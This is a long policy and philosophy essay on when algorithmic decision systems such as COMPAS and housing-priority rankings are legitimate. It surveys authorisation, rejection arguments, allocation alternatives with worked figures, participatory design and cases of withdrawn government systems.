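When people have not consented, a decision-maker can still try to justify its power to them. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) proposes that this justification should meet the standard of "public reason". In John Rawls's political philosophy, this means relying on reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. For example, a court could appeal to equal rights or uncontroversial science, but not to scripture.

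Rawls required public reasons only for basic questions of justice and constitutional essentials, such as fundamental rights and the structure of government. He thought shared reasons could settle most of these questions but not most detailed political ones. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the design of decision software raises mainly detailed questions. For example, reasonable people disagree about how a risk score's threshold should balance needless prison sentences against further crimes. Public reason would rule out a stricter threshold for Catholics, but it would not determine which threshold to use for everyone.

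This objection is weaker for a criminal court than for a lender. Lengthening a prison sentence because of a formula that the defendant cannot examine raises questions of liberty and the rule of law, which are constitutional essentials. Stone and Mittelstadt allow an exception for systems that have become part of society's basic structure. Public reason might therefore rule out secret scores at sentencing, even though it could not settle how to design a public score.

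In *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) propose a related standard that also applies to detailed questions. Under their Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it matches their own values or because it sets fair terms for living together. Someone who loses a job or a court case may therefore still have reason to endorse the principle behind the decision.

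Rubel and colleagues develop the test using IMPACT, a system that the public schools of Washington, D.C., used to dismiss roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. IMPACT relied heavily on changes in students' test scores, but the American Statistical Association reports that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such scores. Rubel and colleagues consider four factors, which they also apply to Loomis.

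| Factor | IMPACT | COMPAS at Loomis's sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Teachers explain little of the variation in test scores | Accurate in about 68% of cases, according to researchers associated with Northpointe |
| Responsibility | Scores partly reflect students' poverty and illness | The questionnaire covers parents' separation and relatives' arrests |
| Stakes | Loss of a job and perhaps a career | Prison |
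| Relative burden | Harsher on teachers in the poorest areas, where many minority teachers work | More false positives among black defendants |

Rubel and colleagues emphasize the stakes. Teachers could accept an unreliable score if they received it privately as feedback. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help officials choose treatment and supervision, and warned against using the scores for sentencing. Rubel and colleagues think people could more plausibly endorse the intended use than its use in sentencing. They reject Loomis's complaint that COMPAS took his sex into account, because ignoring sex could systematically overestimate the risk posed by women.

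The test gives clearer guidance than Rawls's restricted version of public reason, but it concerns what people could endorse, which they may never have actually endorsed. Your friend could reasonably endorse your managing the bank account, but you would still need permission. The four factors also mostly describe how a system treats people. Defendants could also demand principles about who may design a risk score, but the factors would not help them choose those principles. Since the test states only a necessary condition, Rubel and colleagues can accept that a system that passes it may need further authorisation.

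### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. Every law restricts somebody's freedom, so they think the problem with power is the inequality between those who decide and those who must accept the decision. If all citizens have equal influence over who holds power and on what terms, they can remain equals even when some of them lose a vote. Equal influence does not guarantee a just result, since voters could authorise a cruel sentencing tool.

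Equal influence does not require a referendum on every algorithm. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, argue that citizens can keep control of their representatives by electing them, voting on their policies and contesting what they do in office. Legislators don't need to be statisticians either. A legislature authorises insurers by setting conditions, such as minimum capital and a ban on discrimination, and leaves the insurers to calculate premiums. Similarly, Wisconsin's legislature could decide whether judges may consider risk scores at sentencing and leave experts to build a tool within the limits it sets.

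The boundary between policy and technique is harder to draw for risk scores than this comparison suggests. Seemingly technical choices, such as using rearrest as the target or labelling a score of 8 "high", can affect who goes to prison. If the legislature only permitted "scientifically validated tools", the vendor would make these choices. To keep control, the legislature would have to specify what the tool should predict, what balance of errors is acceptable and how judges may use the result.

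The authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that secretly selects 100 residents at random as special litter constables and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. You cannot tell this constable from a busybody, so Lazar concludes that the town has not given the constables any authority.

Lazar argues that this creates a duty to explain decision systems to the whole political community, including people the systems never judge. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether those in power are keeping to the terms of their authorisation. This usually requires explaining the system rather than every decision. Even if Wisconsin's voters had approved COMPAS, Northpointe's secrecy would have made it hard for them to check what they had approved.

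No society gives its citizens fully equal influence, because wealth and education affect who gets heard. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can still provide some. But the inequality is especially direct in criminal justice, because nearly every American state bars people in prison for felonies from voting, which excludes many of the people sentencing tools affect most.

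Wielinga and Buijsman therefore think that approval by an elected government may not be enough. Drawing on Iris Marion Young, they argue that institutions should include affected groups, especially oppressed ones, in developing and adopting a system, and should give these groups' views real weight. They recognise that participation can become exploitative if it mainly helps the owner introduce a product smoothly, and suggest paying participants. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, also require participatory authorisation, which they derive from early modern Reformed Protestant thought. They add a constitutional right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy or intrude on conscience.

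### What is new about an old power?

Existing laws let employers hire, lenders set terms and insurers set prices. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such powers need no further authorisation when they are already legitimate. An insurer that replaces a table of accident rates with a machine-learning model may be just as entitled to set premiums as it was before. This concession could exempt most private uses of algorithms from needing further authorisation.

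They argue that automation needs new authorisation when it gives power to someone new or changes the power that someone already has. COMPAS did both. Northpointe gained influence over decisions about people's liberty, and judges began to rely on scores that were hard to examine. Lazar points out that previously no individual could have influenced bail decisions in many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts, but Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

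In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) denies that any such gap exists. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain the argument, power needs democratic legitimation if, for example, it coerces people or pervasively affects their lives. AI does neither by itself, because it always works inside an institution that already has the relevant power. On this view, if a court has a right to sentence people, buying software does not create a second power that needs its own authorisation.

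Wielinga and Buijsman answer with the examples of search engines and social networks, whose influence could not be so pervasive without their algorithms. They also cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants, rather than elected politicians, chose to introduce decision systems. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a relation is new if either the parties or the kind of power has changed, regardless of the amount of coercion.

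They are right about transfers of power. If a sheriff let a private security firm take over the county jail, the prisoners might face no more coercion than before, but the firm would still need a right to hold them. But their claim about changes in power is too broad. A court changes how it works whenever it hires a clerk or redesigns a form, and it does not need a new mandate each time.

A narrower test would be whether the original authorisation covers the change. A vendor resembles a clerk if it builds what the court specifies and the court can inspect and alter the result, but it takes over part of the judge's job if it chooses the target, decides what counts as high risk and hides the formula. An insurer would pass if it used a model to estimate claims more accurately under the existing rules. It might fail if those rules assumed that insurers could explain premium increases to customers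 and the model made that impossible.

Even so, several legitimate powers can combine into one that nobody authorised. Each of the 156 employers that used pymetrics to screen applicants had a right to choose its staff and to buy help doing so, but together they gave the vendor an influence over applicants that none of them had alone. Credit-reporting companies gained similar influence in the twentieth century. Congress responded in 1970 with a law that let Americans learn what was in their files and dispute errors, which shows that an ordinary legislature can set terms for this kind of power.

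Himmelreich and his critics disagree less about the remedy than about whether one is needed. Himmelreich mainly opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. Stone and Mittelstadt do not ask for that, and they cite him in support of using existing legislatures and regulators. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) defends democratisation more broadly, arguing that eight common sceptical arguments are plausible at first glance but mistaken.

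### When the supplier sells to everyone

Governments and firms can now build decision systems on general-purpose models, which one company trains and many customers adapt to their own uses. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is the 2023 trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT that answered questions about British government services. They worry that the chatbot gave OpenAI control over the public's access to the state. It only provided information and did not decide who received a benefit, but someone who wrongly concludes from its answer that they don't qualify may never apply.

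The supplier of a general-purpose model holds a different kind of power from Northpointe's. If a state uses such a model to check food-stamp claims, the state's own officials write the instructions. The supplier has not chosen a target or a definition of high risk, so in this respect the state gives away less authority than a court that buys COMPAS. But the supplier decides what the model will refuse to do, how it tends to interpret vague instructions and when a new version replaces it. Each of these choices can affect every agency that uses the model.

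The state may also struggle to explain what it is relying on. Lazar notes that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data or even its size. A particular effect could come from the training data, from later training on human feedback, or from the filters and other software around the model. Even if a state published its own instructions in full, citizens might still be unable to tell why the system treated a claim as suspicious.

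Some of the resulting rules were not chosen by anyone. In Priest's experiment, a complaint's wording sometimes determined whether the consumer got money, although neither the systems' makers nor Priest had decided that it should. In such a case, one can question only the entitlement of the official who chose to use the model.

An official who applies the law may have a right to choose tools for doing so, but not to replace the law with rules that nobody can state. One AI system reportedly learned a state's eligibility rules on its own. If its rules differed from the written ones, the agency would have to correct the system or ask the legislature to change the law, even if the system worked faster and reduced the backlog.

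Private firms have more freedom. A lender that asks a general-purpose model to assess applications is still using its right to decide whom to lend to, as long as it obeys credit law. The larger concern is again the combined effect if many employers and lenders use models that tend to make the same mistakes, because a few developers will then influence who gets work and credit across an economy. These developers may not want that influence or know which applicants it harms, so a regulator would have to measure it across firms.

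*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that some decisions should always involve a person who can bear responsibility for them. These include decisions that affect fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The argument does not depend on models making worse decisions than people, and it takes into account that institutions will face more pressure to delegate as models improve.

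A responsible person has to be present when the decision is made, so having people write the system's rules would not be enough. This requirement would prevent a court from leaving a sentence entirely to a model, but it would not limit how far a judge could rely on one. The judge who rejected Paul Zilly's plea deal after looking at his COMPAS scores was present and responsible, yet the choices of Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, still helped to determine the sentence.

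## Whether to reject machine learning, and what would replace it

Sometimes a system should not be used at all, even with a responsible person present at every decision. Some critics therefore want institutions to refuse to build, buy, use or accept such systems rather than improve them. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt write that abolition will in many cases be more appropriate than finding a way to make a system legitimate.

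Calls to reject machine learning differ in scope. People may reject one system, one use (such as predicting which individuals will commit crimes), all automated decisions with serious consequences, or machine learning altogether. Scope matters because a good reason to keep COMPAS out of the courts may not be a reason to give up spam filters.

### Who refuses what

*When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (Baumer and Silberman, 2011), published well before the COMPAS dispute, gave designers three questions to ask before building anything. Would a simpler tool, or no technology, work as well? Would the technology cause more trouble than the situation it addresses? Does it solve a version of the problem that suits computers instead of the problem itself? Suppose a city plans an app to match homeless people with shelter beds. If every bed is full, the app solves a matching problem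 when the city's actual problem is a shortage of beds. A designer can turn down this project without taking a view on computers in general.

Other critics want to end an entire use of machine learning. In June 2020, the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter, signed by more than 2,000 people, against a forthcoming paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The coalition asked publishers to reject all such research. It argued that records of "criminality" reflect whom the police and courts have treated as criminals, so no choice of data could make the prediction neutral.

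*Race After Technology* (Benjamin, 2019) draws on the movement to abolish prisons. Benjamin uses "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than the open discrimination of the past. She does not reject technology, and contrasts two apps offered as ways to keep people out of jail. Promise monitored people after their release, extending the authorities' reach. Appolition collected users' spare change and spent it on bail for black defendants.

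The *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019), which Hoffmann wrote with nine other scholars, is harder to classify. It pairs each refusal with a commitment. For example, it refuses codes of ethics that protect the makers of a system from responsibility, and commits to a data ethics that changes who holds power. Whether it rejects a particular use of data depends on who controls the data and who suffers the harm. A tenants' group recording evictions in its own neighbourhood could satisfy it, while an agency scoring the same tenants probably could not.

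The demand for a person behind every consequential decision appears mainly in law. European data-protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

McQuillan (2022) comes closest to rejecting machine learning itself, but still leaves room for restructuring AI around the common good. *Resisting AI* argues that the damage AI does to society follows from how it works, so regulation and ethical guidelines cannot repair it. McQuillan proposes that workers' and people's councils decide what technology their communities need.

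Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) sounds equally sweeping but is narrower. It attacks "AI" as a marketing term and urges readers to refuse oversold products, but it accepts well-tested uses of machine learning with a clear purpose, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists examine scans. Opponents of these critics therefore describe complete rejection of machine learning more often than anyone defends it.

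### When the use itself is wrong

The case against predicting individual crimes usually has this form:

1. An institution may not do a certain thing to people, such as jail them for offences they have not committed.
2. The system's purpose is to help the institution do it.
3. Making the system fairer or more accurate would not make the thing permissible.

Therefore, nobody should build or use the system for that purpose.

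The argument applies only to uses of machine learning that its first premise rules out. Someone who thinks courts may never detain people for predicted crimes has a reason to reject risk scores at bail hearings, but not a model used to decide which defendants get a lift to court.

One objection is that rejecting the tool leaves detention in place and gives up a chance to reduce it, since the New York simulations suggest that a model could let courts jail far fewer people. Opponents of detention can reply that their argument also condemns jailing people on a judge's hunch. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a defendant in jail who would have been released if the court had used the model.

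The effect of refusing software therefore depends on whether the practice existed before it. If an institution could not carry out the practice without the software, as with a system that supposedly identifies criminals by their faces, refusing the software prevents the practice. If the practice came first, refusing the software is much easier to justify when the practice is also limited. Otherwise, critics have to compare how the institution acts with the software to how it would act without it.

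### When improvement keeps a bad institution going

Abolitionists often make a different argument, about consequences:

1. Some institutions do so much harm that they ought to shrink or close.
2. Better technology brings them money, data and a better reputation.
3. These make them harder to shrink or close.

Therefore, people should refuse to supply the technology, even if it would reduce some harm now.

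The third premise is a factual claim, and there is little evidence for it, as the history of face recognition showed. It also cannot apply to every improvement. Abolitionists themselves distinguish reforms that enlarge an institution from reforms that reduce its reach, and Benjamin's two apps include one of each. Several American states use software to clear old criminal records faster, which leaves the authorities with less power over the people concerned.

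At its strongest, the argument supports rejecting tools that extend the reach of an institution that ought to shrink. Someone who thinks an institution should exist and work better, as most people think of hospitals, has no reason to accept that conclusion about it.

### A right to a human decision

A broader argument covers any decision that seriously affects someone:

1. People are owed a decision by someone who can attend to their particular case and answer for the result.
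2. Software cannot do either.

Therefore, software should not make such decisions.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined this claim in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for government to treat people as individuals, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none supports a general right. In most cases he would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court when a system violated due process, privacy or equality.

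Accuracy fails as a general ground for rejecting machine learning because machines sometimes decide more accurately than people. The appeal to reasons and attention also fails, because a tired official with 200 files may give neither.

Defenders of human decisions can point to the protections that a bureaucracy builds around its officials, but an agency has already lost those protections if its staff have neither the time nor the power to depart from the score. Language models can handle facts that no form anticipated, which weakens the claim about human attention, but nobody can discipline a model or hold it liable.

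The argument is most convincing when a decision takes away something important and depends on moral judgement or unusual facts. It is weak for routine approvals, such as food stamp renewals, where a family mostly wants the benefits to arrive on time. An agency could respect both interests by letting software approve applications while requiring a person to make every refusal. This would save less money than full automation is expected to, and the agency would still need to check that the software was not sending some groups to the slower human review more often than others.

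### Machine learning as the wrong boundary

McQuillan's argument can be put in similar terms:

1. Machine learning sorts people by statistical patterns and optimises a measure chosen by whoever runs the system.
2. Institutions that are short of money use it to decide whom to exclude.
3. Fairness constraints, explanations and human oversight leave both of these facts unchanged.

Therefore, people should resist the technology instead of trying to correct it.

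Even if all of this is true of welfare offices and police forces, it gives little reason to reject machine learning in weather forecasting, translation or the study of proteins. Ordinary software also already uses machine learning, so a caseworker who refused it completely would have to give up spam filtering, web search and phone dictation.

A rule against machine learning would interrupt harmless work and also miss much of the harmful work. Arkansas cut people's home care with an algorithm that involved no machine learning. An agency that had to give up its model could turn the same patterns into a paper checklist and go on excluding much the same people.

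People who reject machine learning can answer that they object to the power institutions gain over people, and that they are not asking caseworkers to give up spell-checkers. This answer is persuasive, but it no longer supports rejecting machine learning altogether. It supports refusing particular uses, institution by institution, whatever technique they involve.

Bender and Hanna's objection to overselling applies only to products that do not do what their sellers claim. Buyers should refuse those products. As more systems work, however, the objection applies to fewer of them, and anyone who still objects needs one of the other arguments.

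Rejecting machine learning can also mean losing predictions that help people, such as a forecast of which patients need extra care. Institutions can avoid some of this loss by using predictions without making decisions about individuals. A city can forecast how many families will need shelter next winter and rent enough rooms without giving any family a score. But if there are more families than rooms, somebody still has to decide which families get one.

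### Who should get the housing?

Housing aid in the United States is a good test of the alternatives because there is so little of it. According to *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing*, only about one in four or five households eligible for federal rental assistance receives any. Those who received a voucher in 2017 had waited an average of 27 months. Many cities also rank homeless people for scarce housing, as Los Angeles has done with a 35-question survey on topics such as housing history and social ties.

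Street Sheet's *The Hunger Games of Homeless Services* argues for refusing these rankings. Joe Wilson, who runs a community organisation in San Francisco, calls the system "a classic case of shrinking the problem to fit the solution". The article objects that officials start from an inadequate supply of housing and then design assessments that justify giving it to a small minority. This is a strong objection to presenting a ranking as a solution to homelessness, but it leaves open how an official with 100 flats should choose among 1,000 applicants.

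#### Leave it to caseworkers

A caseworker who knows the applicants can notice that one of them is hiding from a violent partner or cannot climb stairs. But the freedom to act on such knowledge also lets the caseworker favour people who are pleasant, persistent or familiar, and an applicant who loses out may never learn why.

Johnson and Zhang (2022) argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* that American social policy agencies mostly use written rules to decide whom to help, and rarely leave the choice entirely to frontline staff. They therefore think it is a mistake in this area to treat this kind of discretion as the alternative to algorithms, as debates often do.

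Staff affect outcomes with or without an algorithm. *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) calls for closer study of how frontline workers use these rankings. Narayanan notes that officials in other settings have manipulated the information they enter so that a system produces what they consider a just result. If caseworkers are doing the same, the published ranking no longer describes how the agency allocates housing.

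#### Publish priority categories

Johnson and Zhang call the usual method categorical prioritisation. Officials choose which facts about applicants count, turn measures such as income into categories, and decide by hand which categories come first. Anyone can read the result, and an applicant can check whether the agency put her in the right category.

Published rules can still go unexplained, as with the priority that many housing authorities give veterans. Johnson and Zhang (2019) suggest in an earlier conference paper, *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, that groups with more political influence may be better at getting priority. People with drug problems face a high risk of homelessness but also stigma, and a model that predicted homelessness might rank them higher than a committee would.

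People also have to prove that they belong in a category. Because so much depends on getting into one, agencies set up demanding checks to keep out people who do not qualify. These checks also exclude people who qualify but cannot manage the paperwork. Johnson and Zhang found this kind of inequality among parents trying to have a school district recognise a child's disability. A model that drew on existing government records might reduce what applicants have to prove, but it would use more data about them without their involvement.

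Real priority lists are often surprisingly short. *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State* (Zhang and Johnson 2023) analyses 1,398 local policies for allocating housing vouchers. Many agencies chose not to draw fine distinctions between applicants. Those that did often favoured people with formal ties to the local community.

Such preferences can work against the people in greatest need. *Memo to Members* (2020), a newsletter of the National Low Income Housing Coalition, summarises a study of 59 housing agencies in Michigan. Agencies in the study favoured local applicants and removed people from waiting lists if they did not answer letters sent to their last known address. Poorer households move more often while they wait, so both practices can direct vouchers to applicants who are better off.

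Priority categories can also create disparities between groups that are not part of their definitions. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used shelter data from a large North American city to model a rule that houses families before single adults. With places for 5% of the shelter population, the rule would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else, because refugee claimants were more likely to be in families. An official may consider this gap of about one percentage point negligible, but it gives refugee claimants a roughly 25% higher chance of a place than others in the queue.

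Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would halve that relative gap. Moon and Guha accept that the choice depends on values. If families are in greater need, narrowing the gap between refugees and others might leave more children in shelters.

Some cities cannot achieve much by reordering their public housing waiting lists. The Furman Center's *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Public Housing* reports simulations for Cambridge (Massachusetts), Detroit and Phoenix in which preference categories had only a limited effect on which types of household got housing. Waldinger's *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (2019) studied Cambridge's waiting lists and found that cities have to trade off giving tenants the largest gains against reaching the most disadvantaged applicants.

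#### Draw lots

A lottery needs almost no information about applicants. Nobody has to convince an interviewer of their hardship, and no official can favour a friend. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be shared, giving each an equal chance is a way of respecting every claim. Lotteries also make it possible to learn whether the help works, because only chance determines who receives it.

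But applicants often have unequal claims to housing. Moon and Guha grant that lotteries and first-come-first-served queues are arguably fairer procedures, but add that ignoring acute need may be ethically or politically impossible. Few people would use a lottery to choose between a family sleeping in a car and one that could stay in a relative's spare room.

Agencies can combine the methods by using broad, published categories to separate clearly different levels of need and drawing lots within each. If a model cannot reliably distinguish the 100th applicant from the 110th, the agency does not know enough to rank one above the other.

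#### Provide more instead of choosing better

All of these methods take the number of homes as fixed. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asks whether an agency should improve its predictions or spend the money on helping more people. He compares the two with what he calls the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = (gain from helping more people)/(gain from predicting better)

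A ratio of 3 means that a small increase in places does three times as much good as an equally small improvement in prediction. In Perdomo's simplest model, the ratio is the square root of the share of variation that the predictions explain, divided by the share of people the agency can help. If the predictions explain 1% of the variation and there are places for 2% of the population, the ratio is 0.1/0.02 = 5. Adding places therefore does more good, relative to improving prediction, when places are scarcer.

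Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the idea to programmes whose aim is to find the people in greatest need. Let α be the share of the population that the agency can help and β the share who count as worst off. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off whom it reaches. If needs and prediction errors both follow bell curves, then

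V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ)/β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off point on a standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that two related quantities both fall below their cut-offs. ρ, the square root of R², is the correlation between predictions and real outcomes.

Imagine a city with 10,000 households in need, of whom 1,500 are worst off. It has 1,000 places and a model with an R² of 0.15. The formula gives roughly these results:

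| Method | Places | Worst-off households reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1,000 | 150 |
| Current model | 1,000 | 350 |
| Better model (R² of 0.25) | 1,000 | 430 |
| Lottery with more places | 2,000 | 300 |
| Current model with more places | 2,000 | 600 |

Improving the model reaches about 80 more of the worst-off households, while doubling the number of places reaches about 250 more. But replacing the current model with a lottery would reach 200 fewer, and even a lottery with twice the places would reach fewer than the current model does. Adding places is a good alternative to refining predictions further, but it doesn't justify ignoring need when allocating them.

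Costs can change whether adding places or improving accuracy is the better choice. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend adding places only if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better predictions, is below the ratio. If a place costs $10,000 a year, 1,000 more cost $10 million, so improving the model would be the cheaper way to reach the worst-off if it cost less than about $3 million. But it may be impossible to build the better model at any cost. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families competition struggled to improve on a formula with four variables.

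This way of counting also undervalues the extra places because it leaves out the other 750 or so households they would house. Perdomo's original version counts everyone's gains. It applies only to things that benefit most recipients, such as housing or tutoring, so neither version applies to decisions about whom to jail.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their results on German records of 553,980 spells of unemployment. Their model had an R² of 0.15. An office that used it to screen 10% of jobseekers would have found 28% of those who stayed unemployed for more than a year, and one that screened 25% would have found 56%. Screening a jobseeker is much cheaper than housing a family, so expanding a screening program is easier to justify than expanding a housing program.

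They also tried a decision tree that asks at most four questions about each person and fits on one sheet of paper. The share of high-risk jobseekers it found was only 1% to 8% lower. If housing data behave similarly, an agency could replace a complicated secret score with a short published rule that anyone can check and lose very little, far less than it would by refusing to target at all.

*Community and data driven homelessness prevention* describes a version of this for homeless services. Researchers predicted which service would best keep each household from becoming homeless again. They then combined the predictions for groups chosen with the community's input, such as families or people with certain health conditions, and turned the results into open priority rules. Machine learning helps write the rules, but a model does not judge individual applicants. This should be acceptable to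 people who object to secret scores, but not to people who object to being judged by a group average, though they would also have to reject most ordinary priority categories.

### Reform around the algorithm

Some reformers accept much of the critique but think that rejecting algorithms leaves too much unchanged. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) describes a dilemma in which reformers seem able only to adopt superficially fair algorithms or to reject them and keep the status quo. He attributes this dilemma to focusing narrowly on the moment of decision and ignoring what comes before and after it.

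Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps. Reformers first ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. They then look for two kinds of reform. A relational reform reduces the inequality that exists between people before the decision, and a structural reform reduces the harm that follows from an unfavourable result. They ask whether an algorithm could help only after these two steps.

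In pretrial justice, relational reforms include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, which can all reduce crime. A structural reform would stop treating jail as the normal response to risk. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. Algorithms could then help direct support to people at high risk, or show how the courts treat different groups.

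Chouldechova's proof that fairness criteria conflict still holds under Green's reforms, but the reforms either narrow the difference in reoffending rates that causes the conflict or make the conflict matter less. If people who are flagged get a bus ticket to court instead of being jailed, those flagged by mistake have little reason to complain.

Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give a philosophical reason for looking beyond the decision. Fairness researchers usually imagine a fair state, such as equal error rates, and adjust the algorithm until its results look closer to that state. Fazelpour and Lipton argue for starting from an actual injustice, finding out what causes it, and asking who is responsible for changing it. In housing, for example, a disparity might arise because an agency sends letters to old addresses, a problem that correcting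 the scores would not fix.

The weakness of this programme is that it works slowly. Better schools may reduce crime in fifteen years, but courts have to make bail decisions now. Green's method is more compatible with refusing algorithms than it first appears, because he expects it to show that many are unnecessary or harmful, and he wants the public to decide whether to use them at all.

Narayanan is more interested in redesigning the organisation that makes the decisions, which he calls an "algorithmic bureaucracy". He thinks critics who concentrate on which systems to build are asking a vital but blunt question. He sees a large range of reforms between adjusting a model and abolishing it, and hardly anyone has studied them.

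One of Narayanan's proposals concerns goals, which a model needs in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot state their values in advance and instead discover them by choosing between actual policies. Narayanan gives the example of vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to one study, giving scarce doses to the most socially active people would save vastly more lives than giving them to the oldest. Someone who had agreed to the goal "save the most lives" might still object to a policy that put partygoers ahead of frail pensioners.

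Narayanan therefore suggests choosing goals while building and testing models, so that people can see what each goal would mean in practice and revise it. He also wants agencies to mix written categories with predictions. He warns that without such a process, technologists may set the goal according to what is easiest to build. He argues that algorithms for allocating donated organs have put total benefit above other considerations without much public debate.

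A second proposal is to give the staff who deal with the public some freedom to handle cases that nobody foresaw. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who could not get a plainly racist post removed because neither its picture nor its caption broke a rule on its own. Judges who override risk scores often do so for a moral reason that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Narayanan would like software that explains its decisions, handles simple appeals and passes unusual cases to a person. He wrote in August 2025 that such systems were not close. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but an agency would still have to show that the software's explanations were true.

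He also wants agencies to count costs they usually ignore. If a slightly more accurate model is so hard to explain that staff spend far longer on appeals, a simpler one may be better. Counting these costs could also give agencies a reason to refuse machine learning where proper appeals would cost as much as it saves.

### Giving decision subjects a say

Most of these reforms depend on someone choosing the goal well. Participatory design would let the people affected help choose it. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with computer scientists so that employees could influence the technology their employers introduced.

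A well-known example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities. An algorithm then treated the models as votes on where each donation should go. The process improved the distribution of food and revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions. The participants had real influence over the goal, but the charity had already chosen the question they were working on.

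Critics worry that institutions will stop well short of this. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked forms of participation from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and classed consultation without power as tokenism. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that people already help build these systems without pay or influence, for instance when a website makes them label images to prove they are human. They call the use of participation to improve a company's image "participation-washing".

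The charge is fair when the institution has made every important decision before consulting anyone. A housing agency that has already bought a scoring system can ask homeless people to comment on the wording of its questionnaire and then advertise the system as community-designed. The people consulted would have done unpaid work in support of a decision they might have opposed.

Participation gives people real influence if it starts before the agency buys a system and if participants can see the costs and alternatives and reject the system. The agency in the housing example could show a panel of current and former applicants how many of the worst-off households each method would reach. The panel might choose a short published rule with lotteries for close cases, or decide that the money for a better model should pay for more rooms. The panel would still have to work within a budget that others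 had set, and people who never reached the waiting list would have no place on the panel unless the agency sought them out.

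## Bans, court rulings and withdrawn systems

Governments have stopped using many automated decision systems. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 cases from Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States in which a system was paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mainly in 2020.

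### Why governments stop

Policing and law account for 32 of the 61 cases, and welfare for 12. Agencies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases are bans or moratoriums, mostly on face recognition, that seem to have come before any use. Many cases had more than one reason.

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
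| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Poor performance appears more than twice as often as official concern about privacy, fairness or bias. That fits Wang and colleagues' argument that predictive systems tend to fail by their own standards. Officials may also find it easier to admit that a system didn't work than that it wronged people. The "legal action" category includes city council votes for a ban, which make up nine of its 19 cases.

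The study can't show how often governments abandon such systems, because most governments keep no public list of the systems they use, and an agency that quietly drops one leaves little evidence.

Stopping a system already in use often took years. Australia's "robodebt" scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those spent out of work. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove the calculation wrong. Redden and colleagues report that the government kept the scheme for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and lawsuits. The German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, more easily. It had invited outside researchers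 to evaluate a trial, and their review informed the decision.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

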